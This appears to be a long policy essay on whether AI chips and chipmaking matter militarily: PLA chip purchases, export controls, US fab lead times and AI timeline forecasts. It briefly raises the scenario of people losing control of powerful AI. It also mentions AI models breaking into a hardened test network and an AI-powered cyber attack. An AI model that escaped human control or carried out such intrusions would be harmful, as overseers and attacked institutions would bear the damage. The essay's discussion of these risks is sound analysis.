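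Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three of the requests, which asked for at least eight Nvidia H20 chips to run DeepSeek's R1. The minimum is probably eight because of the memory R1 needs. The model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The original H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so seven chips would barely hold the model and leave no room for the text it is processing. Eight chips provide 768 gigabytes.

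A headquarters can run a capable planning assistant on one server. One PLA request for an "intelligent decision-making" system specified only four graphics cards. Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China, and its main processor is a 5 nanometre-class chip.

For this kind of advice, the quality of the model matters more than the number of copies. A general needs one good plan, and the harm from a subtle mistake in it could far outweigh the price of a server. War games need more computing because a staff might want to play through a campaign thousands of times with small changes.

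Targeting also needs many copies, because the work grows with the number of sensors. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* explains that China expects to win future wars by controlling information, and that AI is becoming critical to combining and analysing sensor data. But older chips can do this work if there are enough of them, because each sensor report is a small task and a delay of a few seconds is often acceptable.

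For a brigade using a distant data centre, the hard part may be keeping the connection. Jamming would cut the brigade off, so it may want its own server. Eight chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each need about 11 kilowatts, plus cooling. A truck-mounted generator can supply that, though it needs fuel and gives off heat that an enemy can detect. More efficient chips would help, but less than they do on a small drone.

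### Weapons research

AI can help researchers design aircraft, missiles and materials, write simulation software, and search for ideas that a human team would miss. Thubron reports in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that Chinese military groups that sought Nvidia chips worked on weapons research, war games and simulations of nuclear explosions.

Much of the computing used for nuclear weapons isn't AI in the usual sense. A nuclear simulation divides a warhead into small pieces and calculates how pressure, heat and radiation move between them. It usually needs numbers with about 15 digits, because small errors build up over millions of steps, while AI models work well with two or three. Nvidia has cut high-precision performance in some of its newest AI chips to make room for more low-precision arithmetic, so an older chip can be the better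 choice for nuclear simulations. Nuclear weapons don't depend on 2 nanometre chips. The United States and the Soviet Union designed hydrogen bombs with computers far weaker than a phone, though better computers let researchers replace some tests and explore more designs.

Weapons research may depend more than other military uses of AI on the newest models, and through them on the newest chips. If a model can find a better radar coating or a quieter submarine propeller, it needs to do so only once, so the best model is worth far more than many copies of the second best. Extra computing can also help, because a lab can let a model work on a problem for longer.

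The benefit would come slowly, because the lab still has to build and test the design, and the armed forces then have to buy it.

### What China's military actually buys

In June 2026 the corporate intelligence company WireScreen published *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, the largest study so far of Chinese military purchases of AI chips. It covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 (a version for the Chinese market) in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

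Most of these chips were not the newest available. About three-quarters of the mentions of those four models are of the A100 and A800, which belong to the 7 nanometre class. That share is high partly because the A100 was on the market longer. SMIC can also make chips in that class, and in 2024 the National Academies described a Chinese AI chip as a rival to the A100. So the records are good evidence that the PLA wants AI chips, but not that it needs leading-edge ones.

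The quantities are mostly small. Thubron notes that many records are for a single eight-chip server or rented computing. The largest contract WireScreen found, for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, cost about $55 million. That is less than 2 percent of the $3 billion that 100,000 AI chips would cost.

Purchases continued after the period WireScreen studied. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Buyers often hid the chips in large orders with many other products.

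Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*, which cites a Reuters investigation. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that it bought two more in September. The October chips went to the university's management school, which is unlikely to use them to design missiles. More worryingly, its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts in January, each worth about 441,000 yuan ($62,000), for access to eight-chip H200 servers to fine-tune AI models.

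Renting is hard for the United States to stop. The chips can stay in a commercial data centre while a military customer sends its work over a network, so there is no shipment for customs officers to seize. WireScreen found one PLA contract of this kind worth $2.8 million. At the rate the university paid, that sum would rent about 200 chips for a year.

Military units sometimes want AI chips for work other than AI. In January 2024, a PLA cyber unit asked for servers with A100-class chips that could run Hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by making huge numbers of guesses. AI chips are good at this because they can make many guesses at once.

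Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Nvidia interpret these purchases in opposite ways. CSET, which published the study of PLA requests, concludes that American AI hardware helps China's military modernise and that looser export controls would help it further. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, makes the same case. Nvidia calls this "silly". Its spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, argues that China has plenty of its own chips for military purposes and wouldn't rely on a few dozen second-hand ones.

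Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but it is right that the known purchases are small. The true total is probably higher because public records leave out secret purchases, though some of the records are requests that may never have led to a purchase. Nvidia doesn't explain why buyers would take trouble to obtain American chips if Chinese ones were just as good. Some were willing to use shell companies or to put Nvidia chips inside Chinese-branded servers. They may want Nvidia's software or need to run a model that works only on its chips.

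The PLA may benefit most from advanced chips that it doesn't buy itself. CSET found that it uses language models that companies trained on American chips. A commercial lab pays for the huge training cluster, and a military unit needs only a server to run the trained model. Blocking chip sales to the military does little to stop the PLA from using these models, so a government that wanted to prevent it would have to restrict chips for the whole Chinese AI industry.

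In 2022, before the main export controls began, CSET's *Silicon Twist* found that China relied on foreign chips, but warned that even a nationwide embargo could have serious limitations and might harm American interests. The record since then supports the warning about limitations. WireScreen found failed tenders, shortages and higher costs, but restricted chips kept appearing after every new round of controls.

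### Can cheap electricity make up for worse chips?

Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so cheap power helps a country that tries to catch up by running more of them, but only to a limited extent, because electricity is usually a small part of the cost of an AI chip.

A $30,000 chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts uses about 49,000 kilowatt-hours if it runs continuously for four years. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $3,900, or 12 percent of the combined cost of the chip and its power. Halving the price of electricity would reduce that combined cost by only 6 percent.

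Now suppose an older chip draws the same power but does a quarter of the work, so the owner needs four:

| Choice | Chips | Electricity for four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new chip, power at $0.08 | $30,000 | $3,900 | $33,900 |
| Four older chips at $30,000 each, power at $0.08 | $120,000 | $15,700 | $135,700 |
| Four older chips at $30,000 each, free power | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
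| Four older chips at $5,000 each, power at $0.08 | $20,000 | $15,700 | $35,700 |
| Four older chips at $5,000 each, power at $0.04 | $20,000 | $7,800 | $27,800 |

Cheap electricity makes older chips the better buy only if the chips are cheap enough to nearly match the new one. If they cost as much as the new chip, even free electricity doesn't come close to making up the difference.

Restricted chips in China are not that cheap. The 56 that C4ADS counted cost an average of about $30,000, and the two H200s in October cost about $61,500 each. The table also leaves out buildings, cooling and the equipment that connects the chips. Four chips need more of all three than one chip does.

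A buyer may also be unable to get four times as many chips at any price, in which case cheap electricity wouldn't help. ICLE reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money.

A chip's energy efficiency matters more when electricity is scarce. If a data centre can get only 100 megawatts from the grid, chips that do twice as much work per watt double what the whole site can do, even if electricity is cheap. An American company waiting years for a grid connection may therefore have a stronger reason to want leading-edge chips than a Chinese company with plenty of power.

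### Autonomous drones

On a small drone, a computer's power use matters because the battery adds weight. The price of the electricity is irrelevant, since a 20-watt computer uses less than a fifth of a cent's worth in an hour.

Batteries for small drones store roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so an hour of computing at 20 watts takes about 100 grams of battery. A chip that needed four times as much energy for the same work would draw 80 watts and need 400 grams. The extra 300 grams might use up most of what a two-kilogram drone could carry. The designer would also have to get rid of four times as much heat.

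The weight penalty is smaller on shorter flights. A drone that attacks after 15 minutes needs only a quarter as much battery for its computer, so the less efficient chip would add 75 grams. A large drone with a fuel engine can power its computer from a generator, so the chip's extra power use hardly matters. Designers can also reduce the penalty by using a smaller AI model or analysing fewer pictures per second.

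Today's drones mostly need AI for limited tasks, such as recognising a vehicle or following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. China's military has more ambitious plans and is experimenting with drone swarms, unmanned combat vehicles and systems that make decisions by themselves, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

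A developer trains the model in a data centre and then copies it to every drone, so the drone's chip only has to run the model and can be fairly old. The PLA asked for an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots, to put in a 33-pound robot dog, though it later withdrew the request. Nvidia's widely used Jetson Orin has a processor made on an 8 nanometre process, several generations behind the newest.

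Drones that operate more independently would need better chips. A small model is enough to recognise tanks, but a drone needs a larger one to navigate on its own, tell soldiers from civilians and change its plan when something unexpected happens. The most capable models today need whole servers to run.

A good enough connection avoids the problem. Jammers can't break the link to the fibre-optic drones used in Ukraine, so a computer on the ground could run their AI. The case for putting leading-edge chips aboard is strongest for small drones that fly far, have no reliable link and must make difficult decisions. Few drones in use today fit that description, but more might if the AI were good enough.

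### Is computing really what holds military AI back?

Sceptics argue that armed forces will run out of other things, such as missiles and officers' time, before they run out of computing power. Suppose an AI system finds 200 targets a day, officers have time to approve 80, and the force has 50 missiles a day to fire. Doubling the computing power might raise the number of targets found to 400, but the force would still hit at most 50. It would benefit if the AI picked more important targets, though probably less than it would from having more missiles.

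Training data can be as scarce as chips. A model trained without examples of an enemy's new radar or decoy may not recognise it, however many chips it runs on. The force has to collect recordings, and people who know the equipment have to label them. Simulations can produce some of the data, but their accuracy is limited by how well their builders understand the enemy.

The Pentagon's record supports the sceptics. The National Academies point out that American companies provided much of what advanced AI needs, including models, cloud computing, AI chips and design software, yet the Pentagon failed to turn this into military strength. The Pentagon's research agency recognised the importance of AI in 2017 and paid for a range of small projects. In 2018 Microsoft decided to build an AI supercomputer, which it announced in 2020. If the Pentagon had wanted to make its own AI chips then, its security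 rules would have limited it to suppliers whose best process was 90 nanometres.

People and doctrine (the accepted ways of fighting) may change more slowly than rules about suppliers. An AI plan saves little time if the commander distrusts it and has the staff check all of it, while a commander who trusts it too much may miss a serious mistake. Armed forces learn how much to trust these plans through exercises and accidents, and faster chips don't speed up that learning much.

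The sceptical view is weakest for cyber attacks. They don't use up missiles, and AISI's models did work without human help that normally needs a skilled team. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack has already disrupted online services at a British government department for days. Defending against such attacks still depends on people and institutions. Britain's cyber agency now advises organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect exposed systems they can't fix. This can take weeks even when an organisation has all the computing it needs.

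## If AI transforms warfare within a few years, can new factories matter?

A fab that a government decides to support in 2027 will probably contribute little if AI transforms warfare before 2030. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production, and chips still need to be packaged and installed before they can run AI. Short timelines raise the value of fabs already running and chips already in data centres. New fabs could also matter if the first powerful AI systems don't decide who wins, because armed forces would then want to run more and more copies of them.

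### What the forecasts date

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would let it do all white-collar work.

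The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The panelists predicted when most of them would agree that AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

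The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough estimate of a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

Some of the gap comes from definitions, because a superhuman AI researcher is a much narrower milestone than the panel's. But Lifland and colleagues think AI that beats top experts at virtually everything could easily arrive before 2028. Such AI is at least as hard to build as AI that beats good professionals, so the two groups also disagree about timing by about two decades.

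The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the evidence that changed Lifland's mind came out. It may also have been too cautious about the near future. Its median expert forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to finish software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

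### Evidence of faster progress

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published new evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR unusual access. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of an index that combines benchmark scores.

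METR attributed most of the speed-up, at a guess about 80 percent, to AI helping with the research. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even in their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4 percent.

This is strong evidence that AI progress has sped up at one company, but weaker evidence for any particular timeline. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's overall progress only doubled.

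Getting from "twice as fast" to "superhuman in 2027" also takes extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 percent.

These forecasts also move quickly. In January 2026 the same group did not expect fully autonomous coding until the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole group expected a harder milestone in 2027. A government that planned a fab around the January forecast would have seen the date move by several years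 while the fab was still in early construction.

METR says in its report that it is confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training. AI progress can therefore accelerate without a matching surge in new chips, which slightly weakens the case for rushing to build fabs. AI progress still depends on chips, because the AI assistants run on them, and so do the experiments that test the assistants' ideas.

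### Why none of these is a military effect date

A superhuman AI researcher would at first work inside one company, making better AI. METR found that Anthropic hadn't released the models behind its speed-up. Armed forces couldn't begin to adopt such a model until the company supplied it. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian in January that people were starting to notice the "enormous inertia" of the real world, according to HotNews.ro.

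This gap depends on the use. New AI could improve hacking within weeks, since hacking needs no new equipment. Planning tools might take a few years, and a new fighter or warship usually takes more than a decade to enter service. The gap can also be negative, with military uses arriving before the forecast milestones. Neither milestone has arrived, but the models that broke into AISI's hardened test network already have an obvious military use.

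The claim that AI will transform warfare in 2028 is stronger than the claim that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Such a fast change is plausible for cyber attacks but hard to believe for air or naval combat, unless AI also makes weapons development and military bureaucracy much faster. Someone who accepts the shortest AI forecasts could still reasonably expect the broadest military effects in the 2030s.

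### How long a new fab takes

The best-documented American case is TSMC's first fab in Arizona. On 15 May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a plant for 5 nanometre chips that would process 20,000 wafers a month, with construction to begin in 2021 and production in 2024. TSMC says volume production began in late 2024. The project therefore took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, roughly as planned, and delays explain little of that time. When the fab opened, TSMC had been making 3 nanometre chips in Taiwan for about two years.

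| Fab | Announcement | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | Late 2024 | About 4.5 years |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | About 4.7 years |
| TSMC Tainan, extra 3 nm fab | October 2026 | First half of 2028 (planned) | 1.2 to 1.7 years |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | January 2022 | 2030 (planned) | At least 8 years |

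The Tainan fab, in southern Taiwan, stands out for its speed. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC announced it on its October earnings call because customers wanted more 3 nanometre chips. The table probably understates its lead time, since a company can prepare a site before announcing a fab. Tainan also already has 3 nanometre fabs, so TSMC can copy a working layout and borrow engineers from them. Even so, the contrast with Arizona suggests that much of the American lead time comes from building in a new place.

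Shortages of money and customers can delay a fab. Intel announced its Ohio site in 2022 and planned to start production there in 2025, but slowed the work while it was short of both. Its next Arizona fab is due sooner, reportedly by the end of 2028. Subsidies can help with problems like Intel's, but they also take time. The CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, but TSMC's final award came only in November 2024, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*. By then, TSMC's first Arizona fab was about to open.

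The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab is complete, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that equipment was due to start arriving there in the fourth quarter of 2026 and is due at the third fab in September 2027, while the fourth fab's site is being prepared.

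If the second fab keeps to its schedule, it will need only about nine months from the first machines to volume production, after more than three years of building. The same interval would put the third fab's first output in mid-2028. The third fab may take longer because TSMC plans to use a newer process there.

TSMC's planned American investment reached $165 billion in 2025, and People News reported a figure of $265 billion this year. The company is also considering sites in Texas. But over the next two years, the United States can get new leading-edge chips only from fabs that companies decided to build long ago.

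### From the first wafer to a working data centre

It is reasonable to allow a year between an AI chip fab's opening and its first useful result. In that time, wafers spend months in the fab and the packaging plant, a manufacturer builds the chips into servers, and a data centre installs and tests them. A company can then run an existing model on the chips immediately, but training a new one takes perhaps another year.

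Designing the chips is usually less of a problem. An AI chip takes around two years to design once its main features are settled, and engineers can do that while the fab is being built. But they can't start much later than the builders, because chip companies plan several generations ahead and design each chip for a particular node.

The table below shows the dates for a fab that a company decides to build in January 2027, assuming 18 months to volume production in Tainan and 54 months in Arizona.

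| Step | At Tainan's pace | At Arizona's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production starts | July 2028 | July 2031 |
| First AI chips installed | July 2029 | July 2032 |
| First new model trained on them | July 2030 | July 2033 |

If the fab were built at Tainan's pace, a chip design started in January 2027 wouldn't be ready until six months after the fab opened, so the fab would begin by making older designs.

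A new process also takes time to reach large volumes. TSMC's 2 nanometre process entered high-volume production in late 2025 but brought in only 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects capacity for that family of processes to more than double in 2027. A country that needs large numbers of chips should probably add another year to these dates.

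### The argument that factory policy comes too late

These lead times support an objection to chip subsidies. If AI takes off (begins to improve itself quickly) before 2029, the chips that matter will come from fabs that already exist or are nearly finished, and no new subsidy can change where those fabs are. If the decisive events happen before 2031, a $20 billion government investment in a fab due to open that year won't affect them.

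A stronger version of the objection is that a fight over who gets the hardware could make it harder for governments to cooperate. On such a short schedule, the leading companies would be months apart, and the main danger might be that people lose control of the AI. Governments would then need to work together. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

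Supporters of building fabs reply that nobody knows when AI will transform warfare, and that the timeline may be neither short nor long. A fab takes two to three years to build in Taiwan or four to five in Arizona, and its chips can be designed during construction. A decision made now can therefore change how much computing power each country has in five or six years. That would be useful if AI transforms warfare in 2033, which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would still consider early.

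The reply is correct about 2033, but it doesn't address the objection, which is about 2028. If the decisive events come by 2029 or 2030, the new chips would arrive during or after them. The two sides mostly agree on how long fabs take but disagree about how likely the decisive events are to come by each date.

The objection is much weaker against export controls on finished AI chips. A rival that can't buy chips this year has fewer to install next year, and its models may be worse a year or so after that. These controls can matter even if takeoff comes in 2028 or 2029. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work, perhaps until around 2030, because they affect fabs before they affect the chip supply. So someone can consistently think that new factories come too late and that controls on chip sales are worth having.

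A deliberate slowdown would also weaken the objection. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown this year and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. If the companies delayed a superhuman AI researcher from 2027 to 2031, a fab approved now would open at about the right time, even at Arizona's pace.

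### Short timelines make existing fabs more valuable

The objection is about fabs that nobody has started building. Short timelines make fabs already in operation more important, because there is no time to replace them.

Even a small fab can make a lot of AI chips. A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimetres, so a 300 millimetre wafer has room for roughly 65 of them, and about 40 would work at a 60 percent yield. The 20,000 wafers a month that TSMC planned for its first Arizona fab could hold 800,000 working processors. Some of Nvidia's newer AI chips join two processors together, so the same wafers would make 400,000 of those chips. One month's wafers would still supply four times the 100,000 chips that CSIS gave for a leading American training run.

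In practice the fab has other customers, and it can't finish the chips alone. Its AI processors have gone to Taiwan for packaging, and the memory comes mostly from South Korea. If Taiwan were cut off in 2028, the Arizona fab could produce large numbers of processors that nobody in the United States could turn into AI chips. On a short timeline, a packaging plant and a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory would probably help more than another fab, and both should be quicker to get.

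The same reasoning applies to fabs that are close to opening. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, the building is finished and engineers are installing the machines. A government that speeds up visas for those engineers, or makes sure the site has enough power, could gain some months of production in 2027 or 2028, which is sooner than a new fab could produce chips at any price.

Chips already in data centres also become more valuable, though how much more depends on how fast the stock is growing. Suppose a country expects its AI computing capacity to triple in a year. If its chip supply stops in January, it will end the year with a third of what it expected. It would still have its old chips and perhaps a large lead over its rivals, but a rival with its own fabs could keep adding chips, even slow ones, and begin to catch up. Losing Taiwan's output would therefore hurt within months, while a new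 fab would take years to help.

Installed chips would matter even more if the best models leaked. Lifland and colleagues think that if companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and maybe the model itself. Both countries could then have equally good AI, and the one with more chips could run more copies. Better security at AI companies is therefore an alternative use for money that might go to fabs. It protects the lead the chips helped create, and it takes effect sooner than new fabs would.

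### Would chips from 2032 still be useful?

Suppose the forecasters are right and a superhuman AI researcher appears in late 2027, while the first chips from a new American fab are installed in 2032. Whether those chips have any military value depends on what happens in the four and a half years between.

New factories would matter very little if the first country to get AI that could transform warfare quickly gained an advantage that nobody could undo. It might disable its rivals' weapons through cyber attacks, or use AI to invent weapons they couldn't counter. New factories would also matter little if people lost control of AI. In either case, the outcome would depend on the chips of 2027 and 2028.

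The other possibility is a long contest in which several countries have very capable AI and each wants to run as much of it as possible. Computing capacity would then limit how much work a country could do, a little like its supply of skilled workers. Suppose that checking all of a country's military and infrastructure software for weaknesses would take a million AI chips a year, and the country can spare 200,000. It would then take five years, and attackers would have that long to find the weaknesses first. New chips in 2032 would still help, especially since the software would have changed by then and need checking again.

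Judging by history, a military contest over AI would probably be long. The United States had atomic bombs four years before the Soviet Union, and the arms race still went on for decades. AI could be different, because a country that leads in AI research could use its AI to extend that lead, which was never possible with nuclear weapons. But the inertia that delays AI's military effects would also make it harder for any country to win before its rivals could react.

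Chipmakers expect demand to last. Observer reports that TSMC expects its investment from 2026 to 2028 to be substantially higher than in the previous three years. A fab takes years to earn back its cost, so TSMC must expect strong sales into the 2030s. Its customers are mostly commercial, so this doesn't show that the chips will have military value. If companies will pay for the fabs anyway, subsidies would change only where they are built or how soon they open.

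Powerful AI might also reduce the need for new fabs. If AI researchers found ways to run the same models with a tenth of the computing power, existing chips could do ten times as much. So far, people have tended to use more AI as it gets cheaper, so demand for chips might not fall. Still, a better algorithm can spread to every data centre in days, much faster than a new fab can be built.

### Could AI itself build fabs faster?

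If AI could cut the time to build a fab from four and a half years to one, the objection to new factories would be much weaker. The evidence that it could is indirect. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. The panel's milestone covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, and the harder of Lifland's two milestones is about white-collar work. AI could reach all of these milestones and still be unable to do the physical work of building a fab.

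Some of the work on a fab looks suitable for AI, such as drafting permit applications, planning deliveries so that crews don't wait for parts, and finding out why a new production line is spoiling wafers. AI can do less to shorten the time concrete takes to set or the queue for ASML's EUV machines.

Suppose an American fab takes 54 months: 12 for design and permits, 30 for construction, and 12 for installing and tuning the machines. If AI cut the first stage by three-quarters and the last by half, the total would fall by 15 months to 39. A fab started in January 2027 would then open in April 2030. To save much more time, AI would have to speed up construction, probably with robots that would have to be built first.

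TSMC's plans in Tainan suggest that fabs can be built much faster with existing methods. The company is experienced and knows the site, and it expects to finish there in less than half the time it needs in Arizona. Some of that experience can be applied elsewhere. For example, TSMC has brought its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027. Copying a working fab next to an existing one may be the most reliable way to build quickly, with or without AI.

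Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is developing with Tesla and SpaceX, is a more extreme test of how quickly a new American factory can start production. Observer reports that it aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though Musk acknowledged considerable uncertainty about those dates. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own. If a newcomer did reach volume production in 2028, it would be evidence that American lead times are much less fixed than TSMC's and Intel's records suggest.

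## If AI takes a decade or more, does a lead in chipmaking last?

The chipmaking lead of the United States and its allies will probably last into the mid-2030s, but counting on it much beyond that would be risky. China already makes usable AI chips, on older processes and in small numbers, and will probably need most of another decade to produce its own EUV machines in quantity. The lead could matter a great deal if AI transforms warfare in 2032, but if that happens in 2042, China may have caught up years earlier. American export controls may help China somewhat, because they give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia.

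### How long a lead is useful

A lead in chipmaking gives a military advantage from AI only after AI has changed what armed forces can do and before rivals catch up in chipmaking. Suppose China catches up with the United States in 2036. If AI changes military capabilities in 2030, the United States has six years in which it can run more or better AI. If the change comes in 2037, the lead ends before it can give that advantage, however large it is today.

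The advantage would fade over several years, because countries keep using chips they bought earlier. Suppose the United States installs 10 million AI chips a year, China installs 1 million, and each chip lasts five years. At the end of 2035 the United States has 50 million chips and China has 5 million. If China matches American purchases from 2036, it has 14 million chips at the end of that year and 32 million at the end of 2038, and does not reach 50 million until the end of 2040. The gap in computing power would probably close faster, because newer chips are more powerful.

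### Controls on chips and controls on machines

The United States uses export controls to delay China from catching up and to limit the chips it has in the meantime. The main rule dates from October 2022. Rasser and Wolf (2022) explain in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that it restricts finished chips separately from the means of making them.

The controls on chips bar anyone from supplying the most powerful AI chips to China without an American licence. This applies even to chips from Taiwan, because every fab uses some American equipment and the United States claims authority over what that equipment produces. The controls on chipmaking stop American companies from selling China machines for making advanced logic chips. They also bar Americans from servicing such machines in Chinese fabs, and block American parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own.

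Controls on chips take effect sooner. An AI company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them, so a ban on sales starts to affect its models after about one to two years. Even before then, the ban limits how many copies of existing models the company can run.

Controls on machines take more like five years to work, because they affect fabs first. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and by about 2023 this was clearly holding SMIC back. The ban on servicing can work faster, because it affects production lines that are already running.

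The 2022 rule was meant to freeze Chinese logic chips at roughly the 16 and 14 nanometre nodes. It came too late, since SMIC was selling 7 nanometre chips by July 2022, according to ICLE. But the controls did limit quantity. SMIC had planned to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nanometre wafers a month, and ICLE puts SMIC's output in the low tens of thousands.

### If powerful AI is near, denial could be decisive

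Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for denying China chips in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to make. He argued that better algorithms wouldn't reduce that number, because companies spend the savings on making smarter models.

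Several American companies would have the chips, but it was unclear whether China would too. Amodei feared that if it did, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and combine the AI with its huge industrial base. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They could use it to build even better AI, which might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

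Amodei didn't think smuggling would defeat the controls. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, and some had probably reached China illegally. But he thought it would be much harder to hide purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion.

This argument only requires China to stay behind until powerful AI arrives and its owners have had time to use it. The argument is strong if powerful AI arrives in 2028 and weak if it arrives closer to 2050, the median date that experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute for a broad milestone. Chips withheld from China in 2026 would be scrap by about 2030, 20 years before that date.

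Anthropic has since repeated the case with a new date in *2028* (2026). The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and suggests that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that a government could field a new AI capability in weeks, which is believable for hacking but not for most weapons. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would benefit from the controls. But Amodei has also argued against the interests of Nvidia, which has a large stake in Anthropic, according to Semafor. When the United States moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he called the idea "crazy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

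### If it is far off, controls may build up a rival

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in January 2025 that the chip ban might help in the short term but in the long run would create competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, two industries the United States dominates.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the chip analyst Dylan Patel explained how a lead in chipmaking could be lost in an interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). Chinese companies that can't buy the best foreign chips have to buy Chinese ones, and the government heavily subsidises their production. Nvidia and TSMC lose sales that would have helped pay for their next generation. After enough years, China could have more chipmaking capacity than the rest of the world and sell subsidised chips to everyone.

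Patel concluded that the controls would guarantee a long-term Chinese victory unless AI changed society within five to ten years. Critics of the controls often quote the prediction without the condition, but Patel expected AI to make massive changes fairly soon.

In a March 2026 interview, Patel added that the United States could win without superhuman AI. He estimated that American companies were investing nearly $1 trillion in data centres that year. If those data centres earn good returns, their owners can build more, and the American lead in computing grows by itself. If the returns are mediocre, the United States will have spent heavily on chips that soon go out of date, while China has time to build its own complete supply chain. The timeline that matters may therefore be how soon AI pays for itself, which investors will know well before people agree on whether AI is superhuman.

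In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Thompson proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei have its chips made at TSMC, while closing the loopholes in the ban on selling China chipmaking equipment. He mainly wanted to make China depend on Taiwan again, so that it would have more to lose from a war. The plan would also take orders away from SMIC and keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, the Nvidia software that ties customers to the company's chips.

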